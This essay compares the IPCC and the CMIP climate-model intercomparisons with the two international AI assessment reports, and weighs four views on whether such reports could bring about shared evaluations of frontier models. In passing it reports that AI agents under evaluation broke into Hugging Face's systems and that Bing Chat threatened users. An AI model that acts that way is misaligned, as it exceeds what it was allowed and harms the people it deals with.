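# Feeding shared AI model evaluations into international scientific assessment reports

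## Assessment reports, climate model comparisons and AI evaluations

In an assessment report, appointed experts weigh the existing research on a subject for governments, normally without doing new research. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports are known by number (AR6 is the sixth). Two newer series cover artificial intelligence: the International AI Safety Report (AI Safety Report) and the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), which the United Nations set up in 2025.

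Climate science also has the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run the same experiments on their climate models and publish the output in one format, in rounds that supply the IPCC's reports. Tests of the most capable AI models have no common programme on that scale. Companies, outside groups and governments run these tests, mostly to their own designs and schedules, and the experts who write the AI reports work with whatever results are available. One idea is to use the reports to change this. AI developers might produce results in a certain form by a certain date if they knew that an official assessment would use them.

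### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Representatives of its 195 member governments take the major decisions in plenary sessions (IPCC, 2024). Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write each assessment, and they enlist hundreds more for particular topics. Thousands of outside experts comment on successive drafts, and review editors check that the authors address the comments. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways of limiting it. The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023 and will end with AR7.

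The IPCC conducts no research of its own, runs no models and takes no measurements of weather or climate, according to a companion fact sheet (IPCC, 2024). Its authors read what others have published and state their confidence in each finding, based on how strong the evidence is and how far the sources agree. AR6 cited more than 66,000 sources. Authors give most weight to journal articles, but may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they check the quality themselves.

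Each working group also sets a cut-off date for the research it will consider. For AR6, a journal had to have accepted a paper by a date roughly one to three months before the authors finished their final draft. A better paper that came out a month after the cut-off had to wait years for the next assessment cycle.

Governments treat assessment report authors as the authority on a subject, but under these rules they depend on what other people chose to study. If nobody has run a fair comparison of two models, the authors cannot run one themselves and can only point out the gap.

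### From experiment to paper to report

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) fills a large part of that gap for climate models. A climate model is a computer program that uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice behave. Many research centres have built their own, and the models' results differ in ways that are hard to interpret if each centre has run a different experiment. CMIP, which belongs to the World Climate Research Programme, therefore writes common experimental protocols and helps to distribute the output. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design of the current round.

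In one CMIP experiment, a centre first runs a control simulation, in which greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use stay at their 1850 values. After at least a hundred simulated years, it starts a second run from that control, in which atmospheric carbon dioxide jumps at once to four times its pre-industrial level and stays there. In earlier rounds, this second run lasted 150 simulated years. The CMIP7 protocol recommends 300, because a longer run gives a firmer estimate of where the temperature finally settles.

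Although the real atmosphere will not behave like this, the experiment is useful because every model gets the same shock, so differences in the response come from the models. The quadrupling run is one of a small set of experiments, known as the DECK, that a centre must run to take part in CMIP. The protocol has no specific requirements for how a centre brings its model to a steady state beforehand, and only encourages the centre to describe in detail what it did.

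The centre then puts its output into the standard format and places it in the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of public data archives. From here on other people can do the work. Suppose a scientist at a university with no climate model of its own wants to know how sensitive the models are to carbon dioxide. The usual measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. For each year of the quadrupling run she reads off two numbers: the global warming so far, T, and the imbalance N between the energy that reaches the planet and the energy that leaves it. The imbalance shrinks as the planet warms, roughly along a straight line,

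N = F − λT,

where F is the initial push from the added carbon dioxide and λ measures how quickly warming restores the balance. Where the line reaches N = 0 the warming stops, at T = F/λ. Quadrupling is two doublings, and each doubling adds about the same push, so half of that figure is the model's sensitivity. She repeats the sum for every model in the archive and can then ask why some come out higher than others.

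If a journal accepts her paper before the cut-off date, the IPCC's authors can weigh it alongside other evidence, such as thermometer records of warming. For the quadrupling run, then, CMIP's organisers write the protocol, the centres run it, outside scientists analyse the output, and the IPCC assesses their papers. According to Dunne and colleagues, CMIP has played a central part in every IPCC report since the project began, and its open archive has let researchers test ideas without running their own simulations.

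That account comes from people who help to run CMIP, and they admit that the modelling centres bear most of the cost while much of the credit goes to whoever publishes the analysis. The centres' reasons for accepting this are important for AI, where model developers would bear the cost.

### What an AI evaluation is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. To evaluate one, testers give it a set of tasks under stated conditions and score what it does. The simplest evaluations look like school exams. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in July that the best score on it had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and scores have kept rising since. Other evaluations give a model a computer, some software tools and a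 long task, and check whether it finishes.

A third sort of evaluation tests for dangerous capabilities, and its results can change what a company does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

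A score from any of these depends on the test setup as well as the model. The setup includes the tools, prompts, computing effort and software around the model. A model that can search the web and spend an hour on each question takes a different test from one that must answer at once from memory, even if the questions are the same. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further and holds that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. Readers may therefore learn very little about which of two models is more capable by comparing their scores on the same benchmark, unless the setups also match.

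Three kinds of organisation run these tests. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models, usually before release, and publish as much of the results as they choose or the law requires. Independent evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also test frontier models, sometimes jointly.

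Access to AI models and their test data is unequal. The UN panel found that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluation methods themselves, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Any outside climate scientist can download every centre's simulation of quadrupled carbon dioxide, whereas AI researchers outside the companies can usually query a commercial model for a fee but may be unable to repeat the tests that its developer ran on an unreleased version or with the safeguards off.

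A shared evaluation is one test protocol that testers apply to several developers' models so that the results can be compared. It is the closest equivalent in AI to the quadrupling run. Public benchmarks are a partial version, since they give every model the same questions, but a protocol in the CMIP sense would also have to specify the test setup, or at least require each tester to describe it. Governments have not agreed on such a protocol. The UN panel lists "no comparable evaluation standards" across jurisdictions among the signs of a fragmented regulatory landscape.

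### The two AI reports

The AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The British government, which hosted the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver the report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition on 29 January 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Within months the writers concluded that the field was moving too fast for one report a year, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They added two shorter Key Updates, on 15 October and 25 November 2025, before the second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. More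 than 30 people wrote that edition and over 100 experts contributed. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one representative to its advisory panel. The secretariat is split between Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and also helps to produce the report that assesses such tests.

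The UN panel has a more formal basis. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a body of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the panel must elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and their terms run to 11 February 2029, as Minkara (2026) notes for the UN's information centre in Washington. The members chose Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, so Bengio has a leading role in both AI reports.

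The panel first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report about three months later. In the 1 July press release announcing it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised a first comprehensive report for 2027. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the comprehensive report will go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and others, when it convenes in New York in May.

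The panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. It announced the first on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The brief covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 November, the UN's innovation network (UNIN) listed a later brief, on how countries can build AI capacity, in its library as *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

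### Assessment demand

Like the IPCC, both AI bodies review existing research and run no tests, so any influence they have over what gets tested must come through other people's expectations. Assessment demand is the incentive to produce results in a common form and by a certain date because an assessment report will use them. There is at least a hint of this incentive in climate science, where Dunne and colleagues recall that modelling centres in the sixth round of CMIP were eager to finish all their simulations in time for AR6.

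The phrase covers three separate effects, and an AI report might achieve one without the others. The first is participation, meaning that a developer that would otherwise have stayed out runs the test or lets somebody else run it on its models. The second is comparability. If every large developer submitted results to the UN panel but each had picked its own tasks and test setup, the panel could not compare the results. The third is timing, since even a flawless comparison is of no use to a report if it arrives after the cut-off date.

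In climate science, participation, comparable results and timely results do not all have the same origin. The common protocol comes from CMIP, a research programme that scientists run, and the IPCC provides at most a reason to follow it and a target date. To get comparable results for an AI report, someone would need to set a common protocol, whether the government institutes, the independent evaluators or the developers themselves. The report would also have to deal with a handful of competing companies, whereas the IPCC relies on research centres that already publish their output. Which of the three effects could the AI Safety Report, the UN panel or a later intergovernmental body bring about?

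## Four views on whether reports can bring about shared evaluations

People who write about AI assessment reports mostly want to know how to inform governments, so we have to infer their views on whether reports can bring about shared evaluations from where they think a report's information should come from. Some expect a trusted panel to get it from companies. Others want the reports to keep summarising research while someone else sets up a regular way to get information from developers. A third group wants legal requirements to produce the evidence first. The fourth view comes from climate scientists who want to make routine model runs a standing service instead of relying on a burst of research before each IPCC report. They wrote about climate models, so applying their argument to AI is an inference.

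### A trusted panel

In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt (2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running the AI company Inflection at the time, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

Suleyman and Schmidt started from the problem that lawmakers did not know what AI could do or how fast it was changing, and that much of the most advanced work took place inside companies. Their panel would therefore collect basic information about which models exist, what they can do, their technical specifications, and who is deploying them where. Computer scientists would run it. Like the IPCC, it would do no research of its own, and it would also make no policy proposals. They thought these limits would keep the panel clear of conflicts of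 interest, so that both companies and governments could trust it.

From these premises they concluded that the panel would increase openness "even before legal mechanisms come into play". Companies would have a trusted body to report to, and the panel's work would create expectations and standards for what to share. If a company refused full access, the panel would gather whatever information was public.

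Suleyman and Schmidt say little about why a company would respond, beyond remarking that such standards would leave room for openness "in a tight commercial market". One possible reason is that a panel would put the same question to every developer. A developer that publishes an unflattering test result on its own gives its rivals something to use against it. It has less to lose by answering when its rivals are asked too, and it has to explain a refusal.

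The idea had support from people whose own companies would have had to answer. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles a week later, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was a co-author. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that "we have to start with something like the IPCC" and "then build up from there", as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*. He hoped for an eventual equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, for AI safety research, so he seems to have regarded reports as a first step.

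This support is weak evidence that developers would cooperate. A company risks little by endorsing a panel that cannot compel it to do anything, and Suleyman and Schmidt also wanted politicians to learn more before they rushed into "over-regulating". The comparison with the IPCC is also weaker than it looks, because the IPCC's authors do not have to persuade companies to share secrets. Almost three years after the proposal, when both AI reports already existed, the UN panel found that developers largely choose which test data governments see.

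Even if the argument is right, it is mostly about participation, and comparable results would still need a common protocol.

### A supply line to the reports

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) worry about the same shortage of information in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, but they do not expect a panel to end it by asking for the information. Their paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. Its 24 authors do not all agree with every point.

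Pouget and colleagues argue that an ideal assessment would be fast, rigorous, broad and accepted by governments everywhere. These aims conflict. Requiring peer review, for example, excludes the most current information, which companies hold privately. Involving governments makes the findings easier for them to accept but slows the writing. Since no single body could meet every aim, Pouget and colleagues recommend two reports. Governments would help to write a broad UN report over a cycle of several years, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on advanced AI, which would continue to synthesise research without conducting new studies.

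Neither report would solve the problem of private data. The AI Safety Report then in preparation relied on published sources and had no way to take in proprietary or classified information. Its writers could have approached companies one at a time, but conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition might have affected what the companies shared. Pouget and colleagues concluded that the field needs a general, established channel from industry to scientists, which would also serve researchers not working on the reports and make companies' disclosures more consistent. Trusted intermediaries could run the channel, and government AI institutes looked like good candidates. Reporting duties and safe harbours (rules that protect a company from penalties for what it discloses in good faith) would give developers a reason to supply accurate information.

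There is little evidence on whether developers would use the channel, which is the point that matters most. Pouget and colleagues cite one workshop participant, who said companies were interested. They mention public bodies and industry nonprofits in other fields as precedents, but leave the design to others. Their comparison with the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation is fairly close. Governments supply data to the committee and comment on its drafts, but do not approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of the technology.

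*Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, 2025) describes a version for the panel the UN later created, with governments as the intermediaries. Governments would collect and analyse most of the data, and the UN would collate their reports and send back questions. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks in this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses national self-assessments of nuclear risk. This would cost the UN less than doing the work itself. But some frameworks of this kind rest on international agreements that oblige governments to monitor a risk, and frontier AI has no such agreement. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the scheme would also depend heavily on two governments.

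A channel for sharing evaluation results does not by itself make them comparable, because developers choose which tests to run. A government institute could make results more comparable by running the same test on every model.

### Law first

Evaluation results cannot be shared unless someone writes them down. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that companies often have good reasons not to record results, or not to publish the ones they record. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it, although other researchers could have learned from one. Companies may avoid recording dangers even internally, because lawyers warn that such documents can lose them a lawsuit.

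Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence may be a fair reason to postpone the ban but is a poor reason to postpone the labels, which usually cost much less and supply some of the missing information. They conclude that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence.

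Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory measures. Developers would register frontier models and assess their risks, and an independent third party would also assess the risks and report on its access, methods and findings. Authorities would get the full documents, and the public would get redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, which might push companies towards the best current practice. In reply to the objection that these measures would be a burden, Casper and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding ones. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments, although laws have since changed.

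*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends several forms of "evidence-generating policy" to better inform later decisions, because it considers the scientific foundations of modern AI immature and finds no rigorous science of AI evaluation.

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the first AI Safety Report, distinguishes generating evidence from synthesizing it, and both from forming a scientific consensus, in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). He calls the AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy and thinks synthesis should remain its main purpose, since that already takes its contributors many months. He looks to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to form the consensus.

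Bommasani wants scientists to agree on how to evaluate models, among other things, and the lack of agreement leaves a gap in the case for relying on law. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But scientists have not agreed on what the state of the art is. To do so, they would need to settle which tests measure what they are supposed to measure and how much those tests cost to run. A legislature could avoid this problem by naming a test. Bommasani gives the example of a rule requiring developers of AI agents to run CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and report their scores. Such a rule would also have to specify the test setup.

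Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They found the article's milestones too vague to be workable and objected that it did not disclose five authors' ties to industry. They also feared that companies would use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies once did. The two sides disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts AI, but they have similar views on whether people should actively seek evidence in the meantime.

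Customer demands could partly replace legal requirements. A bank that will not buy a model without certain test results gives the developer a commercial reason to produce them. Casper and colleagues do not rely on customer demands, since all 15 of their proposals are goals for regulation. A bank would also be more likely to ask about errors in its own accounts than about biological weapons, a large part of what the AI reports have to assess.

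If the law-first view is right, the reports use evidence that other people have produced for other reasons. A developer that files a risk assessment because the law requires it would file the same document even if the UN panel did not exist.

### A standing service

Even a legal duty does not ensure that anyone repeats the same measurement year after year. Some climate scientists see a similar weakness in CMIP and want to make part of climate modelling operational, like a national weather service that issues a forecast every day whether or not anybody is writing a paper. Jakob, Gettelman and Pitman (2023) write in the abstract of *The need to operationalize climate modelling* that scientific curiosity has driven most of the development of climate models. They argue that the models now underpin decisions across the world and should become operational to be of most use.

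Bjorn Stevens, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology who helped to design CMIP6, wants to separate CMIP's research from its service to the IPCC. The institute's *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science* summarises his 2024 commentary. CMIP began so that a handful of groups could compare their new models. It has since grown into an estimated $3 billion use of research infrastructure to support the IPCC and climate services. Stevens thinks that this serves society less well than it needs and stifles researchers. He would build a separate operational infrastructure for routine projections and free CMIP from the IPCC's cycle.

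Gavin Schmidt (2024), in *Operationalizing Climate Science*, shows the problems that outdated input data cause in practice. CMIP's simulations of the past need data on greenhouse gases, air pollution, the sun and much else, and the data stop a few years before the runs have to be ready for the IPCC. For CMIP6 they stopped in 2014, so scientists who wanted to explain the unusual temperatures of 2023 had no standard runs that covered the year. Outside the IPCC, two major reconstructions of recent weather also relied on old data. They used predictions of solar activity from around 2004, which are now about half a solar cycle off.

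In 2023 he and other scientists proposed updating the inputs and repeating much of the earlier analysis for the years since 2003. He now wants a first estimate of each year's inputs by the following July. Modelling centres could then add a year to their runs, and scientists could analyse the results before the World Meteorological Organization's annual climate report in November.

The case for a service is that people who use climate data want the same product on a regular schedule, while researchers want the freedom to ask new questions, and a research programme that works to the IPCC's timetable serves both groups badly. CMIP's own leaders accept much of this argument. In *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data from the Coupled Model Intercomparison*, Hewitt, Flato and colleagues (2025) propose extending the simulations of the past every year and updating the projections every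 five years. They would test these activities with the aim of running them semi-operationally, separately from CMIP's research.

The difficulty with a sustained service is money and control. Dunne and colleagues reply to its advocates that no modelling centre, country or international body yet has the necessary capabilities. Workshop slides from CMIP (2024) describe the governance and funding mechanisms as unclear. According to Gavin Schmidt, some agencies dislike the word "operational", apparently because it suggests an open-ended commitment that would limit their freedom over their budgets.

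These proposals still have deadlines. Gavin Schmidt's timetable ends in a report each November, and Hewitt and colleagues would time the projections for the Global Stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris Agreement that governments hold every five years. But the work would become routine, and a result that missed one report would be ready for the next.

None of these climate scientists argues for a service to test AI models, but the premises of their argument hold up fairly well when extended to AI. The AI Safety Report's writers found even a yearly report too slow, so regular measurements would be useful to them. AI researchers also have little reason to repeat old measurements. Bommasani observes that they give surveys and meta-analyses less prestige than new findings, and rerunning an old test on a new model presumably brings even less.

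AI models soon solve most of a test and evaluators have to replace it, whereas a climate service would add each year to the same record. Gavin Schmidt describes a milder form of this problem. The people who prepare CMIP's input data often revise the data for past years when they add recent ones. The new data then do not continue smoothly from the old, so centres find it hard to extend a run without restarting it. An AI service would likewise have to run old models on each new test to continue its trend, which it could do only while those models remained available.

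### Where the views are compatible

The four views largely fit together. Suleyman and Schmidt, Pouget and colleagues and Bommasani all want a report's authors to assess research and leave the testing to others. Pouget and colleagues' supply line depends partly on legal reporting duties, and a standing service could feed it. For example, a law could give a government institute access to every frontier model, and the institute could run a common test every few months. Report authors would read the results and point out what the next version of the test should cover. A panel with no powers could come first, much as Hassabis suggested.

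The four views disagree about what would bring about shared evaluations. Only Suleyman and Schmidt argue that companies would share information in a common form because an assessment panel wants it. Pouget and colleagues see the reports as a good reason to build a channel, but think developers need other reasons to use it. In the law-first and standing-service views, the results would exist anyway, and the reports would be one of several uses for them. Someone can therefore want both good reports and shared evaluations while doubting that the reports would bring the evaluations about.

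### Where they part

The views rest on different answers to six questions, including why climate centres joined CMIP. If the centres joined because the IPCC would use their results, the trusted-panel view has a real precedent. The law-first view would be better supported if the governments that fund the centres had required them to take part, and the supply-line view is better supported if CMIP's organisers and archive did most to bring them in. The standing-service view depends on the centres having had their own scientific reasons to join, because it would free CMIP from the IPCC's deadline.

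Each view also depends on what the rules of the AI reports allow. A panel can draw information out only if its authors may request it from companies and use the replies. A supply line requires that authors can accept results that an intermediary vouches for. The law-first view requires only that they can cite documents that developers had to publish. A standing service requires that they can cite a dataset that keeps changing.

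The views differ most on when developers will cooperate. Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal depends on developers answering public requests when no law requires it, even if the answers are embarrassing. Pouget and colleagues' proposal depends on developers answering when someone they trust protects their secrets and the law puts some pressure on them. Casper and colleagues' case is strongest if voluntary requests fail. A standing service could start with released models but would need developers' help to evaluate models before release.

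All four views assume that better results would let authors conclude more, but some depend on this assumption more than others. A standing service costs money every year, so it is worth funding only if repeated, comparable measurements let authors answer questions they could not answer from scattered results. A trusted panel or a supply line would be somewhat useful even if it led only to more disclosure. Mandatory documents can help courts and regulators even if they don't change any report.

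Results also have to get from testers to report authors. In the trusted-panel view, companies send them straight to the panel, which must therefore be able to handle them. In the supply-line view, an intermediary first filters out confidential material. The law-first view depends on authorities publishing enough of what they receive, and a standing service depends on an open archive like CMIP's.

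Finally, deadlines have drawbacks. If a panel's requests come with a date, the case for them depends on the hurry doing more good than harm. An intermediary could reduce the problem by collecting results all year, and a legal duty can be tied to a model's release instead of a report's calendar. The case for a standing service requires that report deadlines do real damage. Climate science offers some evidence of such damage. Hewitt and colleagues report that a consultation found that modelling centres could not sustainably continue as they had in earlier phases of CMIP.

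## Whether IPCC demand brought climate centres into CMIP

The hope that demand from assessment reports will encourage shared AI evaluations rests on the belief that climate modelling centres produced comparable results because the IPCC needed them. The dates fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if the centres had wanted to compare their models anyway and found the IPCC's schedule convenient. The most useful evidence is therefore what the centres did when no IPCC report was due to use their results.

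### The timetable

Every round since CMIP3 has had an IPCC report to supply with results. The organisers skipped the number four so that CMIP5 would match AR5, according to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a history written mostly by people who have helped run the project. The table's last two columns refer to the IPCC's physical science volume, which draws on CMIP most directly.

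| CMIP round | Planning began | Data published from | Centres | Models | IPCC report | Physical-science volume | Journals had to accept papers by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 2004 | about 16 | 23 | AR4 | February 2007 | 2006 |
| CMIP5 | 2006 | 2011 | 26 | more than 40 | AR5 | September 2013 | 15 March 2013 |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 2018 | 49 | about 100 | AR6 | August 2021 | 31 January 2021 |
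| CMIP7 | 2022 | due by the end of 2026 | 27 planning to take part (March 2024) | not yet known | AR7 | in preparation | still to come |

The figure of about 100 models for CMIP6 is an early estimate from climatechange.ie's *CMIP6*. Far fewer ran any one experiment. *Climate simulations for the model intercomparison project CMIP6*, from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), puts the number at up to 49 for each future scenario.

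The number of centres nearly doubled between CMIP5 and CMIP6. The IPCC relied on both phases for its reports, so its demand cannot explain much of the increase. The amount of work expected of centres did change. According to Durack and colleagues, centres had felt obliged to run every experiment in CMIP5, whereas in CMIP6 they had to run only a small core and could choose freely from the rest.

Planning for CMIP6 also began before the IPCC had committed to an AR6. The organisers met in 2013, and the IPCC announced the AR6 schedule only in 2016. As before every round, the organisers first asked the modelling groups whether they wanted another one, and the groups did. But the organisers also had a possible AR6 in mind and wanted to spare the centres a last-minute rush if it came, so the centres were responding more to an expected report than to a request.

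People close to CMIP tend to stress its independence from the IPCC. Balaji (2016), in *CMIP6 and ESGF*, told an audience that IPCC reports were "not directly linked to CMIP", and Durack and colleagues call CMIP and the IPCC scientifically and organisationally separate. They have some reason to say so, since researchers do not like to be seen as suppliers. Outsiders notice the shared calendar, and *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* (2024) describes the CMIP6 timeline as designed to feed smoothly into AR6. Future rounds will keep this arrangement.

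### Comparisons that came first

Climate modellers were comparing their models before the IPCC existed. In 1982, an international project began to compare radiation codes, the parts of a climate model that calculate how heat passes through the air. Even for clear skies, the codes disagreed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide traps only about 4 watts per square metre, so the modellers had an obvious scientific reason to find out which codes were wrong. The US Department of Energy then started FANGIO, a comparison of whole atmospheric models. It included 19 model versions and traced most of their disagreement about climate sensitivity to clouds.

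The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) followed. Planning began in 1989, within months of the IPCC's founding. Each group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 using the same solar energy, carbon dioxide concentration, and observed sea temperatures and sea ice, and delivered its output in a standard format. The aim was to find systematic errors in the models and help groups decide which to fix first. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) notes that 31 groups, almost the entire field, had taken part by 1995.

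AMIP is the strongest evidence against the view that the IPCC brought centres into model comparisons. Nearly every centre joined AMIP, which already had a shared protocol and a common format, though nobody had designed it to supply the IPCC's first report. That report did cite early AMIP results, but it came out in 1990, when the project had barely started.

Computer time was a more practical attraction. The Department of Energy had set up the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to run the comparison. PCMDI could offer time on the laboratory's supercomputers, and Durack and colleagues credit this with attracting 12 international groups. For many participants it was the first chance to run their model for longer than one simulated year.

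By the early 2000s, a catalogue of climate model comparisons listed more than 30 besides AMIP and CMIP, most of them about a particular scientific question. Researchers who model the atmospheres of planets around other stars have since adopted the method, and *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* is patterned on CMIP. They adopted it even though no government is waiting for an assessment report on exoplanets.

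### How AR4 changed CMIP

The IPCC influenced CMIP from the start, although at first it affected the choice of experiments more than the decision to join. A 1992 supplement to the IPCC's first report compared how four coupled atmosphere-ocean models responded to rising carbon dioxide, but four were too few to support firm statements. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues trace CMIP's origins to the need for more such runs and to AMIP's success. CMIP2, which started in 1997, addressed the same question by running every model with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year.

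The IPCC's third report, in 2001, is an example of demand without enough coordination. The IPCC had commissioned 40 scenarios of future emissions and hoped that modelling groups would run them in time for the report. But it approved the scenarios only in 2000, and most groups managed to run just two. To avoid a repeat, CMIP's organisers made scenario runs part of CMIP.

The climate centres that contributed to CMIP3 were partly answering a direct request. The IPCC's third report had called for simulations of more scenarios, with more runs of each. For the next report, a World Climate Research Programme working group planned a standard set of simulations in consultation with the IPCC's leaders. The working group and the IPCC then asked PCMDI to collect and distribute the output, according to *The Earth System Grid* (2007). Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues conclude that supplying the IPCC was a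 core purpose of CMIP3 but a side objective of earlier rounds.

CMIP2+ and CMIP3 allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Around 2000, CMIP2+, an extension of CMIP2, asked centres for many more variables, including daily data where they had them. This took a lot of extra work, was not finished in time for the 2001 report, and collected only 12 complete sets of output. CMIP3 asked for much more, yet about 16 centres took part. It had 12 experiments, compared with two in CMIP2, and its archive grew to 39 terabytes, compared with about half a terabyte for CMIP2.

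The prospect of appearing in AR4 probably helped bring centres into CMIP. But storage and computing had also become cheaper, centres had better software for preparing their data, and sharing data openly had become normal in climate research. The amount of work each centre did changed more than the number of centres, which rose only modestly.

Some climate centres, however, ran new experiments even when no IPCC report was imminent. By early 2007, most of the CMIP3 experiments were complete and the next report after AR4 was six years off. Several groups still ran a further set of simulations of the twentieth century to separate the causes of warming, for example by letting only greenhouse gases change. Durack and colleagues attribute this to urgent scientific questions. The groups never placed these runs in a managed common archive, because the organisers thought the set too small to justify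 a new round of CMIP.

### Where the common format came from

Comparing models in CMIP requires a shared experiment and output that other people can read. AMIP had supplied the shared experiment, but in 1997 centres still used different formats, structures and names for the same quantities, and the archives held tens of thousands of files from dozens of model versions.

The remedy came from scientists who worked with the data, a small group of whom proposed a standard in June 1997. In December 1999 the group agreed to merge it with a rival standard from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. The result, the Climate and Forecast conventions, came out in October 2003, and CMIP3 adopted it. Centres then had to rewrite their output in a format that some of them had never used, so PCMDI wrote a program to help them.

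Flato (2021), in *Impact of CMIP6 in IPCC AR6*, told CMIP's organisers that the common archive allowed the report's authors to present model results consistently. The IPCC's need for usable results may also have helped persuade centres to put up with the conversion, but the IPCC did not write the rules. *Climate, weather, space weather* (2018) says that for CMIP5 too, the data had to be ready in time for the IPCC, while working groups of climate modellers decided what the data had to look like.

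### What the centres told CMIP's organisers

CMIP's project office surveyed modelling centres twice while choosing experiments for the Assessment Fast Track, a short, optional list that should be ready for AR7. The list was called the "AR7 Fast Track" until April 2025, when the organisers changed the name because national and regional assessments also use the results (CMIP, *Update to the name of the upcoming Fast Track*, 2025).

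The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* (2024) reports that 25 centres responded to the first survey and that all of them planned to contribute to CMIP7. The office also asked whether they were interested in running all, some or none of "the Fast Track simulations targeted at IPCC needs". All the centres interested in running at least some said they would give the Fast Track priority. The most common reasons for running only some were that the list was too long and that the centre lacked computing power or storage. Only one centre disagreed with the choice of experiments.

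All 25 surveyed centres intended to run the scenarios of future emissions, while no more than 19 intended to run any other experiment. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues observe that scenarios are central to IPCC reports but of little use for understanding how the climate works, because each one combines so many assumptions. A centre that cared only about its own research would be unlikely to put them first. Centres had already shown a similar preference in CMIP6, where the scenarios were voluntary but, together with the core experiments, account for 8.4 of the more than 15 petabytes in the archive. So outside demand is influencing what centres run, although it need not come from the IPCC, since national governments and climate services also want projections.

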